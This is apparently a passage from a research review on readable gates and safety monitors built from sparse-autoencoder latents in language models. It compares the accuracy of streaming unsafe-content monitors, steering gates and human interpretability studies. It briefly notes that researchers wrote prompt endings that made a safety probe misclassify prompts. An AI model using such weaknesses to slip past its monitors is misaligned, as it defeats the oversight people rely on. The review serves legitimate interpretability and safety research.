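The advantage on responses comes from a single benchmark, SafeRLHF, where the weighted sum scored 88.8 and no other published monitor scored above 63.7. On the other two response benchmarks, the weighted sum averaged about 82, compared with about 84 for the best trained streaming monitor. One possible reason is that Fang and colleagues selected the latents using the training portions of existing safety datasets. If these included SafeRLHF, the latents may fit that benchmark's definition of "unsafe", whereas the other monitors were trained on other definitions. One of the prompt benchmarks also seems to consist entirely of unsafe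 prompts. If so, a monitor that stopped every prompt would get a perfect F1 on it.

Fang and colleagues also tested whether the monitor stops at the right moment. People marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses. The monitor's stopping points were distributed much like these marks, while two trained monitors tended to stop too early. This is encouraging, but the distributions can match even if the monitor stops too early in some responses and too late in others. The distance between the stopping point and the mark in each response would be a better measure.

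Using latents from layer 9 instead of layer 18 lowered F1 by about 20 points. A short formula can therefore fail even with the right number of latents, because the layer they come from doesn't yet contain the necessary information in a suitable form.

### Comparing gates on the same task

The random forest in the table is the closest these six papers come to comparing a sparse gate with an opaque one. It combines many decision trees and had access to about 300 times as many latents as the weighted sum, yet it did slightly worse. This would be strong evidence for readable gates if the comparison were fair.

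However, the two classifiers were trained on different labels. The forest needed a label for every token, but Fang and colleagues only had labels for whole texts. So they took the three latents that best predicted the text labels, and marked a token as unsafe if the text was unsafe and any of the three was active on that token. A forest trained this way mostly learns to detect when those three latents are active. With accurate token labels, it might have beaten the weighted sum.

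Fereidouni and colleagues have a cleaner comparison, though only of dense gates. They used CAST, a hard gate, and DSAS, a graded one, to control the same kind of steering on the same tasks. These are the results without GAPS's coordinate gates. For concept removal, the numbers are the remaining level of the unwanted concept as a percentage of its original level.

| | CAST | DSAS |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma 3 4B | 3.70% | 3.52% |
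| Toxicity, Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.56% | 4.06% |
| Concept removal, Gemma 3 4B | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| Concept removal, Qwen 3 1.7B | 66.8% | 66.4% |

The hard and graded dense gates each did better in two of the four cases, and the differences are small. The choice between them seems to matter little here.

None of the six papers tests a sparse, a dense and an opaque gate with the same intervention, so they can't show how much performance is lost in practice by using a readable gate. The experiments of Fereidouni and colleagues would be a good starting point for this comparison, because they keep the steering vector fixed and compare gates at a similar loss of general ability. One could add a kernel machine and a sparse probe on SAE latents, both trained on the same examples as the dense gates. The experiments already include steering without a gate, the control that was missing for Auto-Patch. On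 toxicity, both dense gates damaged the model's fluency less than ungated steering did for the same reduction in toxic text.

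## Whether people can use a readable probe

Rudin's case for readable models assumes that people who can see a short formula will use it well. With a gate, they might predict when it will fire, notice when it fires wrongly, or delete a feature that doesn't belong. The evidence on whether people can do such things comes from experiments on apartment prices and on a classifier for professions, and the results depend heavily on which of these tasks people had to do.

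### Guessing apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a linear model's weights helps people use it, in four experiments with 3,800 participants. The models predicted New York apartment prices and did not involve hidden states. The participants were members of the public, paid a small amount to do the task online.

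Each participant got a model with either two or eight features, and saw either its weights or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so the groups differed almost entirely in how the model looked. The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 · bathrooms + $1,000 · square feet − $260,000

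In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves. The researchers made up the last apartment, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model values it at $1,516,000, which is $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. This price is too high because the model ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, which participants could see for themselves.

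The later experiments changed one or two things at a time:

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Visible two-feature model easiest to predict? | Visible weights made the overpricing harder to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | yes | yes |
| 2 | 750 | prices scaled down to typical US levels | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | own estimate before seeing the model | not tested | no clear difference |
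| 4 | 800 | warning about unusual apartments for half the participants | not tested | yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

The short, visible formula clearly helped people predict the model's output, but on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who had an opaque eight-feature model. Copying the model would have made participants' final estimates more accurate on average.

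On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who didn't. Another unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, showed no significant difference in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment itself. The effect recurred in the fourth experiment, which no longer asked people to predict the model's price, so it can't be entirely due to people sticking to an inflated price they had just predicted accurately.

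The results with the warning in the fourth experiment fit the overload explanation, though the warning also told people exactly what was odd about the apartment. The warning may not have removed the effect completely, because the remaining difference for the more extreme of the two unusual apartments had a p-value of 0.10.

In the first two experiments, people shown the visible eight-feature model were the worst at predicting its output. Their own price estimates were the least accurate and, on ordinary apartments, the furthest from the model's. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but it is a reason to doubt that displaying all 32 terms of a monitor like NExT-Guard would help someone checking its decisions one by one.

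The weights did help the researchers, who saw that the model added a lot to the price for each extra bathroom and used this to design apartments that it would misprice. Bricken and colleagues similarly noticed a latent for academic formatting and wrote prompt endings that made their probe misclassify prompts. A formula may be more useful for finding weaknesses in advance than for noticing a mistake during a series of routine decisions.

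These experiments cover one type of model, one topic and people with no special training, so experts checking a gate could behave differently. Checking a gate would also be harder in at least two ways. The participants had their own ideas about what an apartment should cost, but few people have an opinion on whether a particular token in a question should get a patch. The participants also understood the model's inputs, such as bathrooms, whereas someone who reads a gate's formula next to a text has to judge from the labels which latents are active. Even predicting what the gate will do therefore depends on the quality of those labels.

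### Deleting the latents for gender

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can correct a classifier by reading its latents. They trained the classifier on short professional biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting either profession or gender. Relying on gender no longer worked on the test data, which had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

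Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Use gradients to estimate which SAE latents, anywhere in the language model, most affect the classifier's output.
2. Have a person inspect each of these latents and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original data with those latents still at zero.

The first step found 67 latents in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma 2 2B. Marks and colleagues judged the latents themselves and removed 55 of the 67 and 43 of the 46, including latents that promote words associated with women. The classifier was an ordinary linear probe on the model's activations, not a short formula, but SHIFT still tests whether people can recognise features that shouldn't affect the decision, which anyone pruning a sparse gate would need to do.

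The table gives accuracy in per cent on the balanced test data. The gender columns measure how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so 50 is ideal:

| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Random latents removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 84.3 |
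| Latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 80.8 | 53.7 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 90.2 | 50.1 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 50.6 |

The concept bottleneck is a classifier whose only inputs are the hidden state's similarities to a list of concept directions. Choosing latents or neurons "with gender labels" means removing the ones that most affected how well the classifier's output predicted gender on the balanced data, which SHIFT isn't allowed to use.

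With retraining, SHIFT did as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. It also raised accuracy on the group that each classifier handled worst from 24.4 to 89.0 per cent for Pythia and from 18.2 to 92.9 per cent for Gemma. Without retraining, SHIFT did clearly worse than the concept bottleneck on Gemma. Marks and colleagues also tried to judge neurons instead of latents, but gave up because almost none of the neurons made sense.

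It is less clear how much of this success came from human judgement. The random control seems to have drawn latents from the whole SAE, and most of those would have had little to do with the classifier. A stricter control would remove 55 random latents from the 67 that the first step found. This would delete, on average, about 10 of the 12 latents that the researchers chose to keep, and so test whether keeping those 12 matters. For Gemma, the person kept only 3 of 46 latents, so removing all 46 and retraining might have worked nearly as well.

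The judges had also designed the experiment, so they knew gender was the problem. Marks and colleagues say users of SHIFT don't need to know the unwanted signal in advance. That is true of the procedure, but a convincing test would need judges who don't know what is wrong with the classifier.

Later work has automated the method. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) and *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, both measure how much of the lost accuracy is recovered by removing latents:

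score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this formula, the SHIFT results above without retraining would score 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma. In the 2024 paper, a language model filtered out latents that it couldn't interpret. SAE scores with and without this filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the filter didn't change the comparison between SAEs much. *SAEBench* reports that human and automated checks both found the automatically selected latents interpretable. But it selects them using a probe trained on gender labels. Someone who has such labels already knows what to look for, and the main attraction of SHIFT is that it doesn't need them.

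### How latents get their labels

Marks and colleagues interpreted Gemma's latents by hand with Neuronpedia, a website that shows the texts on which a latent is most active and the words it makes more or less likely. When there are thousands of latents, researchers usually have a language model interpret them.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to score such labels. A language model writes a description from some of the texts. It then uses the description to predict which texts in a new set activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions.

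Suppose a latent is active on 4 of 10 new texts, and a model using the latent's description labels those 4 and one other as active. The score is 0.9. A model that always answered "inactive" would score 0.6, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of active texts.

This is much better than asking whether a label sounds reasonable, but the score only measures whether a latent is active, while a gate's weighted sum depends on how active it is. A reader could not tell from any label whether latent A in the earlier three-latent example was active enough to open the gate. Labels also tend to describe a latent's strongest activations, but in Dynamic SAE Guardrails the weak activations matter just as much, and they may respond to something else.

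Crowdworkers who rated latents and neurons from Pythia for Marks and colleagues found the latents considerably more interpretable. That makes latents more promising as features for a readable gate. But these ratings are impressions and don't establish that the crowdworkers' interpretations were right. Marks and colleagues also caution that different people may label the same latent differently.

### Plausible labels that mislead

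A neuron's label can fit every example in a dataset and still be wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which all the doctors in a dataset are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that is active on exactly these people could represent "doctor" or "male", and the data can't show which. A model that uses this neuron to choose a masculine word is biased if the neuron represents "doctor", but the choice may be reasonable if it represents "male".

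The training data for SHIFT had this problem because every nurse in it was a woman. Marks and colleagues therefore labelled the latents using examples from a large general collection of text, where the two properties don't always occur together. Someone auditing a gate should also use general text, not only the examples that trained the gate, to label latents.

General text isn't enough if the gate will run on something more specialised. The same 2026 paper cites an experiment where a refusal feature found in chat-formatted text failed to carry over to ordinary web text. The living-room latent that missed the French phrase had a similar limitation. In both cases, the label left out a condition that nobody had thought to test.

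Latents chosen by their published descriptions performed poorly in *AxBench*, which suggests that misleading labels are common. The best protection is to test the label on the gate's own data. One person describes what the latent should respond to, and another uses the description to predict its value on fresh tokens from the texts the gate will read. The tokens should include some on which the latent changes the gate's decision, because mistakes there matter most.

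### Do better labels mean better steering?

If the intervention edits the same latents that the gate reads, it would help if the latents that are easiest to understand were also the easiest to steer with. Wang and colleagues tested whether more interpretable SAEs are also better for steering, comparing whole SAEs rather than individual latents. They trained 90 SAEs, 30 for each of three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

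Each SAE's label score and steering score were averages over 100 latents. To get the steering score, a latent was amplified while the model followed an instruction. A language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the labelled concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single 0 makes it 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

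They then compared every pair of SAEs and counted how often the one with the better labels also steered better. The Kendall correlation was 0.298, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about 65 per cent of the pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 latents active per token. It was slightly negative at around 520 and 820 active latents, but with only 15 SAEs at each level, these two results are compatible with no relationship.

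Even the weak overall correlation may be an overestimate. The first rating measures whether the answer contains the concept named in the label. If the label is wrong, a latent that steers strongly towards something else gets a low steering score as well as a low label score. Bad labels would therefore produce some correlation between the two scores even if understanding a latent were unrelated to being able to steer with it.

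Wang and colleagues also report that the relationship disappears once they select the latents that most change the model's next-word predictions. Selection raised the average steering score for Qwen 2.5 3B, for example, from 0.171 to 0.399. But the correlation they calculated afterwards, −0.069, is between the label score and the *percentage improvement* from selection, not steering performance. If selection raises one SAE's score from 0.1 to 0.3 and another's from 0.2 to 0.4, the first improves by 200 per cent and the second by only 100 per cent, but the second still steers better. The result therefore doesn't show that label quality is unrelated to steering performance after selection.

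The study compares averages over SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the best-labelled latents within a single SAE are the best ones to edit. Testing each latent directly is a safer way to choose which to edit than relying on its label score. The steering score doesn't matter for a gate that only reads its latents and applies some other edit, so an accurate label is valuable there even if amplifying the latent does nothing.

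### How to test people on a gate

None of these studies had people audit a gate that reads activations. Marks and colleagues came closest, but their classifier sorted biographies rather than triggering interventions. The apartment experiments had independent participants and proper controls, but the features were familiar to participants.

In a useful experiment, researchers would build a gate with a known fault, such as reliance on a latent for question marks that happened to predict benefit in the training data. One group of participants would see the gate's formula with labels, another the formula without labels, a third an opaque gate with Shapley values, and a fourth only the gate's decisions. Without being told the fault, participants would try to predict the gate's decisions on new texts, find the fault and correct it.

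Each task needs its own score, because the apartment experiments found that the same display can help people with one task and hurt their performance on another. The experiment should also include gates without faults and count how many useful latents people delete. Otherwise, someone who deleted nearly every latent, as happened with 43 of Gemma's 46, would appear to be very good at finding faults. Finally, the researchers would run the intervention with each participant's corrected gate and measure whether the language model's answers improved.
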